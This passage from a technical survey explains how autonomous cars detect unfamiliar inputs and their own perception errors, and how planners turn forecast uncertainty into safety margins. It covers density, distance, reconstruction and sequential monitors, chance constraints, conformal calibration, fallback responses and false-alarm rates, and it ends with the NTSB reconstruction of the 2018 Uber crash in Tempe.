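Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 among cars. An object 2 units from the centre in the first activation scores 1, while an object 2 units away in the second scores 16.

One bell curve per class may fit the activations badly. Kernel density estimation instead places a small bump on every stored training example and sums them, so the density is low wherever few examples lie. The method is slow with many examples, so *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits it to only a sample of them.

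*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows theoretically that density gives the best possible AUROC if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space. The paper also stresses that density depends on how the space is described. For example, if brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the training data, its density is the same everywhere. If the software stores the square of the brightness instead, the density is nine times higher for a brightness of 0.1 than for 0.9, so bright images look unusual although the images themselves haven't changed.

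Nearest-neighbour monitors measure the average distance from a new input to, say, the 50 closest training examples. They make no assumption about how the data are distributed, but the car must store the training examples and search them.

The *energy score* uses the logits:

$$E=-\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

The pedestrian in the first section, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, has an energy of −4.07. A strange object with logits of 1, −2 and −3 would get the same softmax probability for "pedestrian", 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Its energy would be higher, at −1.07, which could trigger an alarm.

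Other monitors check whether activations stay within the range seen in training. *Outside-the-Box*, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling proposed in 2020, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training activations and raises an alarm for anything outside them. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) records only which neurons in a late layer were on for each training image that the network classified correctly. It accepts a new pattern that differs from a stored one in at most a set number of neurons. With a limit of one and only 1010 stored, 1011 would pass and 0111 would not.

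A single score for the whole image can miss a small unfamiliar object. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, therefore use two monitors. One uses evidential uncertainty to check each pixel for unknown objects, and the other uses nearest neighbours or a mixture of Gaussians to detect changes that affect the entire image, such as fog.

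### Learning from the detector's misses

A monitor can also learn from the detector's mistakes. Engineers run the trained detector on labelled images that it did not train on, mark every frame in which it missed a person, and train a small second network to predict those marks from the detector's activations, leaving the detector unchanged.

*LFA* takes activations from four depths of a camera detector, averages each channel over the image, and learns how much weight to give each depth. The table shows how often it ranked a random frame with a missed object above a random frame without one. Of the two other monitors, one learned from the detector's confidence scores and the other from its last layer only.

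| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last layer | Four layers (*LFA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 85.4% | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 73.5% | 79.3% | 84.2% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 79.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.6% |

The activations gave a much better warning than the confidence scores on KITTI, but *LFA*'s advantage shrank to less than two percentage points on BDD100K, which covers more kinds of weather and lighting.

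Lidar misses seem harder to predict. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored CenterPoint, Autoware's default lidar detector, on nuScenes recordings. They counted a frame as an error if any road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side had no matching box within 3 metres. About 15% of test frames were errors. The monitor summarises each channel of activations in a frame with five statistics, including the mean and maximum. A small network then takes the summaries from the last four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, as input.

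| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score, inverted | 44% | 96% |
| Distance to 50 nearest error-free frames | 62% | 87% |
| Trained network, one frame | 69% | 82% |
| Trained network, four frames | 70% | 76% |

Confidence did worse than guessing at identifying frames with errors. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because such frames tend to contain more objects, and the highest of many confidence scores is usually high. If so, the trained monitors may also be partly learning how crowded a scene is, which would make their warnings useful but vague.

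The monitor raises too many false alarms to be used alone. In 1,000 frames, or about eight minutes of driving, the best version would catch 145 of the 152 errors and raise 643 false alarms. Set to catch only half the errors, it would still raise about 200 false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose it as one signal among several. It runs quickly, taking under a millisecond on a graphics card for the summaries and 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for the small network. It can also predict errors 1.5 seconds ahead with an AUROC of 69%, though some of those errors may already have begun.

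### Redrawing the image

Reconstruction monitors work directly on the image, using an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and tries to redraw it from them. Engineers train it only on ordinary driving images, so it should redraw a familiar street well and a motorised tricycle badly. The difference between the original and the copy is the score. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that such methods need no examples of unfamiliar objects. They also don't rely on the detector's features, which may lack the information that makes the tricycle unusual.

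However, a powerful autoencoder learns to copy in general. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* warns that it may reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs as accurately as familiar ones. The score also depends on how much detail there is to copy, a weakness De Vita and colleagues point out in reconstruction methods for recorded paths. A familiar avenue full of leaves could score higher than a street in thick fog, because fog removes detail.

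A unified benchmark presented in April 2026 tested nine widely used monitors on simulated and real driving images. The monitors came from four families, based on distance, density, reconstruction, and generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. The unfamiliar images were ordinary ones altered automatically with three kinds of simulated weather and four kinds of adversarial attack, meaning small changes designed to make a network fail. The benchmark compared the monitors on AUROC, precision and recall at several thresholds, and running time.

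Distance-based monitors performed best overall and were the most consistent across datasets and alterations, with density-based ones close behind. Reconstruction and adversarial-network monitors varied more, particularly under attacks and complex alterations. Feature distance is therefore a good method to try first on camera images. But the unfamiliar images were made by applying known transformations to ordinary scenes, so the ranking may differ for a new city or a strange vehicle. There is less evidence of this kind for lidar, and in 2025 *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* found no dedicated benchmark for it.

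### A forecaster that predicts the past

An image monitor may not flag a junction where drivers behave in an unfamiliar way. Another monitor can check how road users move. It cannot test whether the forecaster's predictions are wrong at the moment of the forecast, because the future path is not yet known.

*Forecasting the Past*, by De Vita and colleagues, splits a road user's observed track into two halves and uses the first to predict the second. It stretches the first half to an existing forecaster's input length, passes it through that forecaster's encoder, and trains a new decoder to predict the second half as a mixture of Gaussians. The original forecaster stays unchanged, and the car can compute the loss $L$ immediately because it has observed both halves.

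The score is the size of the gradient of that loss with respect to $h$, the input to the decoder's last layer:

$$S=\|\nabla_h L\|$$

De Vita and colleagues' score measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the network's internal representation. On the Shifts recordings, where the unfamiliar scenes come from new cities and wet or snowy weather, the score had an AUROC of 71.0%. Shifts' own baselines, which use one network or an ensemble of five, reached 51% to 53%, and a mixture of Gaussians fitted to a forecaster's internal features reached 56.8%. De Vita and colleagues used that same forecaster's encoder, so the improvement over the mixture did not come from a better encoder.

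The loss alone was almost useless, at 51%. The Gaussian formula suggests one reason. If the decoder predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre and is 1 metre off, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient with respect to the predicted position is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and an error of 0.5 metres, the loss falls to −0.19 but the gradient doubles to 2. The gradient therefore gives more weight to errors when the decoder predicts a small standard deviation.

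An AUROC of 71% is still low for an alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar scenes would also flag about 80% of the familiar ones.

The method did much better in a simple driving simulator. De Vita and colleagues trained it on 10,000 collision-free episodes of a learned driving policy, then compared its scores one second before impact in 1,000 collisions with its scores in 1,000 safe episodes. The AUROC was 96.1% at an intersection, against 64.3% for an autoencoder, and 95.8% at a roundabout, against the autoencoder's 85.1%. Both methods reached 99.9% in the merging scenario. The score took about 3 milliseconds to compute. Detecting failures of the driving policy is a more relevant test than detecting a change of city, but the second before a simulated crash may look far more unusual than the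 second before a real one.

### Adding up weak evidence

A single bad forecast may be bad luck, while a long run of slightly bad ones suggests that something has changed. Sequential tests add up such evidence over time. The classic one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It needs the distribution $f$ of forecast errors in familiar conditions and the distribution $g$ after a shift, and updates a running score with each new error $e_t$:

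$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

The alarm sounds when the score $S_t$ reaches a threshold. If errors average 1 metre on familiar inputs and 2 metres on shifted ones, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, each error adds $e_t-1.5$ to the score. An error of 3.5 metres adds 2, and four errors of 1 metre then remove it. Six errors of 2 metres in a row raise the score from 0 to 3. With a threshold of 3, the run of moderate errors triggers the alarm, but the isolated large error does not.

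In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that errors on familiar inputs fall into a low and a high group and switch between them, whereas ordinary CUSUM assumes that these errors always follow the same distribution. The high group made up 6% of errors for one forecaster on motorways and 42% for another in dense city traffic. The number of road users and their speeds hardly changed when the errors switched groups, so the software could not easily have predicted the switch from the scene.

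The *mode-aware* version assigns each new error to the more likely group, compares it with that group's distribution, and keeps a separate running score and threshold for each group. In simulated sequences where groups tended to persist, the worst-case average delay fell from 18.7 steps to 11.2 at the same false alarm rate. When the group never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8. A possible weakness is that large errors caused by a real shift may resemble those from a busy junction, and the test would then compare them with a distribution in which they are normal.

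The main results also assume a known distribution of errors after the shift. If that distribution is unknown, the method uses the familiar one, moved upwards by a fixed amount. In Guo and Su's comparison, this lowered the AUROC from 95% to 89.5% and lengthened the delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.035, which by the paper's definition means one false alarm every 29 steps.

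DC-MMD, the 2026 monitor by Guo and Su, avoids specifying the shifted distribution. It collects errors in blocks of 50 and looks at consecutive pairs, because the order of errors can change even when their overall mix does not. Four small errors followed by four large ones contain the same values as a sequence that alternates, but the pairs differ. The method then compares the pairs $X$ in the block with pairs $Y$ from familiar data:

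$$D^2=\mathbb E\,k(X,X')+\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(X,Y)$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar pairs and close to 0 for very different ones, and $X'$ and $Y'$ are further random draws from the same two sets. If the sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel and $D$ is zero. Each block adds $D$ minus a small offset to a running score, which cannot fall below zero. With Guo and Su's offset of 0.05, blocks with $D=0.25$ would each add 0.20, and the score would pass a threshold of 0.5 at the third block.

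Guo and Su prove that as the threshold rises, the guaranteed time between false alarms grows exponentially, while the upper limit on the delay grows only linearly. The proof assumes that the shift is larger than the offset, which engineers cannot know beforehand, and that familiar errors keep switching between groups as they did in the training data.

The table gives AUROC and, after the slash, FPR@95.

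| Monitor | Motorway (NGSIM) | Mixed urban (nuScenes) | Dense urban (ApolloScape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of each error alone | 71% / 62% | 64% / 71% | 58% / 78% |
| Ordinary CUSUM | 82% / 44% | 76% / 52% | 69% / 61% |
| Mode-aware CUSUM | 88% / 36% | 82% / 43% | 77% / 51% |
| DC-MMD | 93% / 24% | 89% / 31% | 84% / 39% |

Adding up evidence clearly helps, and DC-MMD performed best on every dataset. All the monitors did worst in dense city traffic, where the car meets the most pedestrians and cyclists.

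### Waiting for the true path

These sequential monitors need the true path, so a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres before it can compute the first complete error of a three-second forecast. The monitor then needs several errors to build up its score. In one of Guo and Su's tests, DC-MMD had a worst-case average delay of about 17.5 steps, which would add another 24 metres at ten steps per second.

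Even this figure may be optimistic. The basic form of DC-MMD can raise an alarm only at the end of a 50-step block, so the shorter delay presumably comes from a sliding version that the paper mentions. Engineers could shorten the wait by checking only the first half-second of each forecast, but this would leave out the later positions, where errors are usually largest.

The car also has to use its own tracker's output as the "true" path. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no forecast or path to compare, so the monitor raises no alarm. A detector that consistently puts her in the wrong place could also produce a smooth, predictable track with small forecast errors.

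### Unfamiliar or wrong?

The main objection to many of these monitors is that they detect unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of a list of unusual driving situations that classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some BMW and Daimler systems operate only in traffic jams.

Guérin and colleagues tested how well six monitors, including Mahalanobis distance, energy and Outside-the-Box, recognised unfamiliar images and how well they caught image classifiers' errors. Across 54 tests, the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. The 2026 driving benchmark ranks monitors by how well they recognise altered images, so it may not identify the best one for catching errors.

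Part of the problem is that engineers usually fit monitors to all the training data, including examples that the network gets wrong. These examples often have unusual activations, which enlarge the boxes that Outside-the-Box draws. Removing them takes almost no extra work and helps slightly. When Guérin and colleagues did so, the monitor caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, and the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

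Feature distance can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs even when the classifier gets all of them wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, so every answer was wrong. Feature collapse had left the dogs' features largely overlapping with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 54%. With larger networks, using only the most relevant features improved AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best features for detecting one set of unfamiliar images made other sets harder to detect, and a car's engineers do not know which features they will need.

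On the Shifts forecasting data, the uncertainty from Malinin and colleagues' ensemble ranked forecast errors well but barely distinguished new cities from Moscow. De Vita and colleagues' score is much better at recognising the new conditions, but they did not test on this dataset whether it rises with the size of the error. Until somebody does, there is more reason for a planner to use the ensemble's uncertainty when deciding how much room to leave.

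De Vita and colleagues also tested their method on artificial shifts in Argoverse recordings. They removed right turns, left turns or fast tracks from the training data and treated them as unfamiliar. The AUROC was between 70% and 79%, better than three standard alternatives. But the results varied between training runs, and unfamiliar tracks often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on the Shifts dataset. An alarm set to respond to large gradients would then sound mostly for familiar driving, and engineers could discover this only with examples of the shift. De Vita and colleagues blame poor training after they had removed so many tracks. The speed test removed about half of them, because its cut-off was the median speed.

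Guo and Su's tests have a different limitation. They created shifts with a method designed to attack forecasters, moving observed positions by up to 1 metre within realistic limits on speed and acceleration. In the DC-MMD tests, this raised the average forecast error by about 150%. Because unfamiliar inputs and poor forecasts almost always occurred together by design, the tests cannot show how the monitor would respond to a new city where forecasts remain accurate.

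In principle, DC-MMD should handle that case well because its input is the forecast error, so unfamiliar streets alone would not trigger it. But $D$ measures any difference from familiar errors, including when the errors are smaller. A long stretch of unusually easy traffic could therefore raise the score, although the car would have no reason to slow down.

Monitors trained on a detector's misses predict those misses directly, which is more useful than measuring how unfamiliar an image is, but they learn only from familiar data. The tests of *LFA* and *TRIM* used training and test images from the same dataset, so they do not show whether either monitor would detect misses in snow after training only on clear weather. Because each monitor uses activations from the detector it checks, snow could cause the monitor and the detector to fail together. A distance or density monitor could check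 the trained monitor by flagging images for which it had little similar training data.

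## Using uncertainty to plan, slow down or stop

An uncertainty estimate makes a car safer only if it changes how the car drives. A planner can respond to the estimate continuously, leaving more room around a pedestrian as their position becomes less certain. The car can also compare a monitor's score with a threshold, and slow down, call for help or stop when the score is too high. A slightly inflated covariance slows the car by a few kilometres per hour, but a false alarm that stops it in traffic can cause a crash.

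### Turning a covariance into a margin

A *chance constraint* rules out any plan whose collision probability is above a set limit. Suppose a woman is crossing the road 20 metres ahead of the car's front bumper. The error in her position along the road is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the limit is 1%. A Gaussian has 1% of its probability more than 2.33 standard deviations to one side, so the car must be able to stop 2.33σ short of her predicted position. If it reacts after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², its highest permitted speed $v$ satisfies

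$$0.5v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 4}=20-2.33\sigma$$

| Stated σ | Real σ | Margin | Highest speed | Stated risk | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.2 m | 38 km/h | 1% | 1% |
| 2 m | 2 m | 4.7 m | 33 km/h | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 m | 2 m | 1.2 m | 38 km/h | 1% | 28% |

The larger covariance widens the margin and slows the car, as it should. In the last row, the covariance is overconfident, so most of the margin disappears. The planner still calculates a risk of 1%, so its own check cannot detect the mistake.

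*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) describes this failure and two that come from too much uncertainty. One is freezing, where the robot finds no plan it is allowed to follow. The other is *probability dilution*, where spreading the forecast over a larger area lowers the calculated probability of a collision. Suppose a small robot touches a person when their centres are within 1 metre in both directions, and it is heading straight for the person's predicted position. With σ = 0.5 m in each direction, the collision probability there is 91%. With σ = 8 m, it is just under 1%, so a 1% limit would allow the robot to continue even though the person's position is highly uncertain.

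Shah and colleagues' planner avoids dilution by keeping the car out of a region instead of limiting the collision probability. It draws an ellipse that contains the other road user's centre with, say, 95% probability, and enlarges it by the size of both vehicles. The region always grows with the covariance. It is larger than necessary to keep the collision probability below 5%, although Shah and colleagues call it the smallest region that does so. A car just outside it can collide only if the other road user's centre lies beyond one side of the ellipse, which has a probability of at most 0.7% if the Gaussian is right. Serfling and colleagues cite several studies in which robots were too cautious, with collisions much rarer than the planner's limit.

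Both planners apply their limit to each time step separately, so a limit of 1% at each of 50 steps could allow a total risk of up to 50%.

### Average cost, worst cases and open options

A planner can also give every outcome a cost and choose the plan with the lowest *expected cost*. Suppose a pedestrian has a 0.2% chance of stepping out, a collision has a cost of 1,000, and slowing down has a cost of 3 but prevents the collision. Keeping the same speed has an expected cost of 2, which is less than 3, so the planner doesn't slow down. A chance constraint that limits the probability of collision to 1% would also allow the car to keep its speed.

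*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb E\,[\,C\mid C\text{ is among the worst }\alpha\text{ of outcomes}\,]$$

Averaged over the worst 1% of outcomes, the penalty is 200 for keeping the same speed and 3 for slowing down, so a planner that minimises CVaR slows down. Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR also takes into account the difference between a bump at walking pace and a crash at 50 km/h. But it uses the same forecast, so if the forecaster leaves out the path on which the pedestrian steps out, the planner will keep its speed under all three rules.

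*Contingency planning* looks for a first action that leaves a safe option open whichever forecast comes true. Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h, 25 metres from a woman who may or may not cross. With the braking figures above, it needs 17.5 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed for one second, it will have only 15 metres left, which is too little to stop. If it slows gently to 29 km/h during that second, it will have 16 metres left and need 12 to stop. It can then stop if she crosses or speed up if she stays where she is.

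Shah and colleagues' planner works this way, with a shared first action and a separate branch for each forecast path. The collision constraint applies in full to every branch, so a path with a probability of 0.02 restricts the plan as strictly as one with 0.9. The weakness is that the branches share only the first step, which lasts 0.3 seconds on the shorter of the two planning horizons. The plan therefore relies on the car identifying the woman's chosen path within 0.3 seconds, when she may still be standing at the kerb.

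In one test example, the planner swerved sharply when given badly calibrated forecasts and stayed smoothly in its lane with better ones. However, the nuPlan recordings behind the simulation contain no class probabilities, so the forecaster designed to use them could not do so in that simulation. This makes it hard to attribute any improvement in driving to class uncertainty.

Tests on recordings are easier to run but can make a planner look better than it is, because they return the car to its recorded position at every step, so its mistakes don't build up. In such a test, *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) reports collisions in 0.96% of cases for a planner that accounts for forecast uncertainty, compared with 3.71% for DIPP, an established planner. The planners also differ in other ways, so accounting for uncertainty may explain only part of the gap.

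### Planning with the most pessimistic model

The methods above mainly handle uncertainty about what other people will do. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, wanted a planner that also allows for its own ignorance. Their method, *robust imitative planning*, trains an ensemble of models on expert driving. Each model $q_k$ scores how likely an expert would be to drive a path $y$ in the scene $x$, and the planner chooses the path whose lowest score is highest:

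$$y^*=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

Suppose three models score driving straight on at −1, −8 and −1, and a slower curve at −4, −4 and −5. Driving straight on has the better average, but the pessimistic rule picks the curve because one model rates driving straight on as something an expert would almost never do.

Filos and colleagues trained their planners in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts that town did not have. The table shows how often each planner reached its destination without an infraction.

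| How the planner scores a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic of the ensemble | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of the ensemble | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Most pessimistic of the ensemble | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Using the whole ensemble clearly helped on roundabouts. Pessimism itself may matter less, since averaging did about as well as the pessimistic rule and each figure comes from only 40 to 70 runs. A single badly fitted model can also dominate the pessimistic rule. Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR over the ensemble as a softer alternative.

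The best planner still failed on 58% of roundabout runs. None of its models was trained on roundabouts, so they could all give a high score to the same wrong path. The rule also always returns a path, even when every model gives every path a low score.

For such cases, an adaptive version hands control to an expert when the models disagree too much, then learns from what the expert does. The models' disagreement gave a useful warning four seconds before a crash, but a single model's score did not. More demonstrations raised the success rate, although Filos and colleagues warn that the method may lose earlier skills. They set the alarm threshold by the share of crashes they were willing to miss, which does not control how often the alarm interrupts safe driving.

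### When caution changes what other people do

A planner can use conformal prediction by keeping the car at least the conformal radius $r$, plus a minimum distance, from the forecast position. But the coverage guarantee holds only while new errors resemble the calibration errors, and the planner can break that condition. For example, engineers might collect the calibration errors while the car drives assertively and pedestrians mostly wait. Once the car adds a margin and slows down, some pedestrians cross instead, and the calibration errors no longer represent the new ones.

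In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecaster that ignored this reaction. A radius of about 0.54 metres, calibrated once, should have covered 90% of paths but covered almost none. Because this pedestrian backs away, she was not necessarily in danger when she left that radius. A real pedestrian who steps forward when the car slows would be more worrying.

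Their remedy starts with a large radius that is known to be safe and shrinks it in rounds. After each round, the method measures the radius $q$ that would have been enough, then allows for the change in behaviour that the next plan may cause. When $q$ is smaller than the current radius, the update is

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the most that forecast errors can grow, in metres, per metre of change in the radius. With $r=2$ m, $q=0.8$ m and $\kappa=0.5$, the new radius is 1.2 metres. In the simulation, the radius settled near 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at its target. On a real street, engineers would have to know $\kappa$ for people they have never observed. The correction mattered little in a second test with small drones, where every method avoided all collisions, probably because the other drones had learned to keep clear.

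*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) found with simulated vehicles that calibrating only once can make a planner too cautious or too bold. It compared this with calibrating in four rounds, each using errors collected under the latest plan. "Misses" are times a vehicle was outside its predicted region, and "success" means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Vehicles and calibration | Misses | Collisions | Success | Travel time |
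|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margin | – | 43% | 57% | 6.1 s |
| Two, once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 7.6 s |
| Two, in rounds | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 6.7 s |
| Two, in rounds with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% | 6.8 s |
| Three, once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
| Three, in rounds | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 13.3 s |
| Three, in rounds with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97% | 11.9 s |

The target was a miss rate of at most 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three. After a single calibration, the regions for two vehicles were so large that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other until time ran out, while the regions for three vehicles missed four times as often as the target allowed. Recalibrating in rounds brought the miss rates close to the targets, but with three vehicles it raised the success rate only when Binny and Dixit also retrained the forecaster. Without retraining, further rounds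 made the regions start to change again.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that repeated calibration of this kind should eventually settle but does not guarantee coverage after each update. Rahaman and colleagues do not solve this problem either. Their method of generating synthetic errors handles external changes, such as denser traffic, and they leave people's reactions to the car for future work. Still, in their simulations, frequent replanning prevented many collisions even when the regions missed their coverage target.

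### Collisions, speed and braking in simulation

A good planner should avoid collisions without driving too slowly or braking unnecessarily. In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured success, speed and acceleration at a simulated crossing where pedestrians react to the car. Their planner predicts how pedestrians will respond to each plan and calibrates separately for different situations. They compared it with an adaptive conformal planner, which adjusts its margin based on its past errors, and a simple planner that uses imaginary repelling forces to steer.

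| Planner, five pedestrians | Success | Average speed | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repelling forces | 68% | 16 km/h | 0.2 m/s² |
| Adaptive conformal | 92.5% | 25 km/h | 3.0 m/s² |
| Separate calibration | 99.5% | 30 km/h | 1.3 m/s² |

The slowest planner succeeded least often, so low speed alone is a poor sign of safety. The adaptive planner changed speed more abruptly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to it reacting only after errors occur. When they added air resistance to the simulation, both conformal planners succeeded in every run, but the adaptive one was still slower and less smooth.

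In a further test, collisions fell from about 3.5% with ordinary conformal bounds to 0.3% with a margin for changes in behaviour. Calibrating all speeds together made collisions more common, because the many small errors at low speed hid the larger ones at high speed. A rate of 0.3% is still one collision in about 330 crossings, which would be unacceptable on a road. The simulation also gave the planner every pedestrian's exact position, so it left out a real car's detection and tracking errors. The method assumes that behaviour changes smoothly, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian may switch abruptly from yielding to crossing.

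Better margins take longer to compute. Wang and colleagues' planner needed about 110 milliseconds per plan, compared with 36 for the adaptive planner. Rahaman and colleagues' planner took up to half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

### From an alarm to an action

When a monitor's score crosses its threshold, the car has to choose a response it can complete in time. The table gives rough figures for a car at 50 km/h. The human response times are assumptions for illustration, and real ones vary widely.

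| Response | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Warn an attentive driver, who starts to brake | 1.5 s | 21 m |
| Slow to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² | 2.8 s | 31 m |
| Stop in the lane at 3 m/s² | 4.6 s | 32 m |
| Hand over to a driver who was not watching | 8 s | 111 m |
| Find a gap for 6 seconds, then pull over | 10.6 s | 115 m |
| Wait for a remote operator's answer | 20 s | 278 m |

The four seconds of warning in Filos and colleagues' test correspond to 56 metres at this speed. That is enough for the car to slow down or stop, but not to hand control to a distracted driver. During a handover, the car must also keep driving with the same perception that triggered the warning. It therefore makes sense to slow down before asking for help. A remote operator can advise a stationary or slow-moving car, but cannot help one avoid an obstacle two seconds ahead.

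If none of this works, the car should reach a *minimal risk condition*, such as a stop at the roadside. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, designers typically run the software for this fallback on a small separate processor, so it still works if the main computer stalls. However, a separate processor does not help the car see a safe place to stop if fog or a dirty lens caused the alarm.

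### 360 false alarms an hour

A monitor that runs ten times a second checks 36,000 frames an hour. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of them, it raises 360 an hour, or one every ten seconds. To raise only one in ten hours of driving, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0003% per frame. The monitors in the previous section have far higher rates.

A *persistence filter* ignores an alarm until it has lasted several frames. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only about once in 28 hours, but a low sun or a wet lens can affect many frames in succession. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the same 360 false frames form about 36 runs an hour, 29 of which last at least three frames. Requiring 20 frames would leave about five false alarms an hour and delay every real alarm by 1.9 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 26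 metres.

A filter that requires three alarms in a row adds more delay if the monitor detects a real problem only intermittently. With a 70% chance of detection in each frame, the first alarm takes 1.4 frames on average, but three in a row take 6.4. Accepting any three alarms out of five frames would shorten the wait but let through more false alarms.

Engineers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm might lower the speed by 10 km/h, while only a strong, lasting one would stop the car. Setting the threshold for ending the response below the one for starting it would keep the car from repeatedly braking and accelerating when the score hovers near the limit.

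### Evidence from cars in service

All the driving results in this section come from simulations or recordings, and none shows an uncertainty score triggering a fallback in a deployed car. The *Sensor-Centric Survey* describes where fallback software runs, but a stalled computer or a failed sensor can start that software without any learned estimate of uncertainty. A simple rule about a blocked lane could also make a robotaxi stop or call a remote operator, so neither action is evidence that a learned estimate played a part.

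To judge a deployed system, evaluators would need records of the uncertainty score, the threshold and the car's response, including false alarms per hour and crashes before which the score stayed low. Results for a planner in simulation cannot replace these records, because the false-alarm rate depends on the fleet's actual roads, weather and sensors.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping suddenly can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm. If the driver following one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car will hit the first at about 38 km/h. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the second can stop in time. Gentle braking is therefore the better response to a doubtful alarm, unless there is evidence of something directly ahead.

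Where the car stops also matters. A car that stops in a tunnel, on tram tracks or just beyond a bend becomes an obstacle, and in fog other drivers may see it too late. Pulling over avoids some of these dangers but requires the car to detect cyclists and parked vehicles when its perception may be unreliable. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

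Bad weather can also make many cars stop at once. If fog stops 300 robotaxis and ten remote operators each spend two minutes per car, the last car will wait an hour, possibly blocking a traffic lane or an ambulance.

Contingency planning can reduce these risks if the car keeps a stopping place within reach before any alarm sounds. For example, it could wait to enter a junction until there is room to clear it, or slow down before a tunnel when its uncertainty is already rising. This adds some time to every journey, but the car does not have to search for a safe place to stop after its perception has begun to fail.

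## Crash investigations in which perception was unsure or degraded

Crash investigations give outsiders some of the most detailed accounts of how perception software behaved on real roads. Three describe this closely enough to compare. They cover a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car, a group of Tesla crashes in poor visibility, and the 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

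### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's outputs, and the table is based on its *Vehicle Automation Report*. When the system first detected her, the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h.

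| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
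| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but the sensors had detected her early and the system reported no fault. The more serious problem was that each time the object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. It then had no velocity for her and usually predicted that she would stay still. If the new label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and none of these predictions had her crossing the road.

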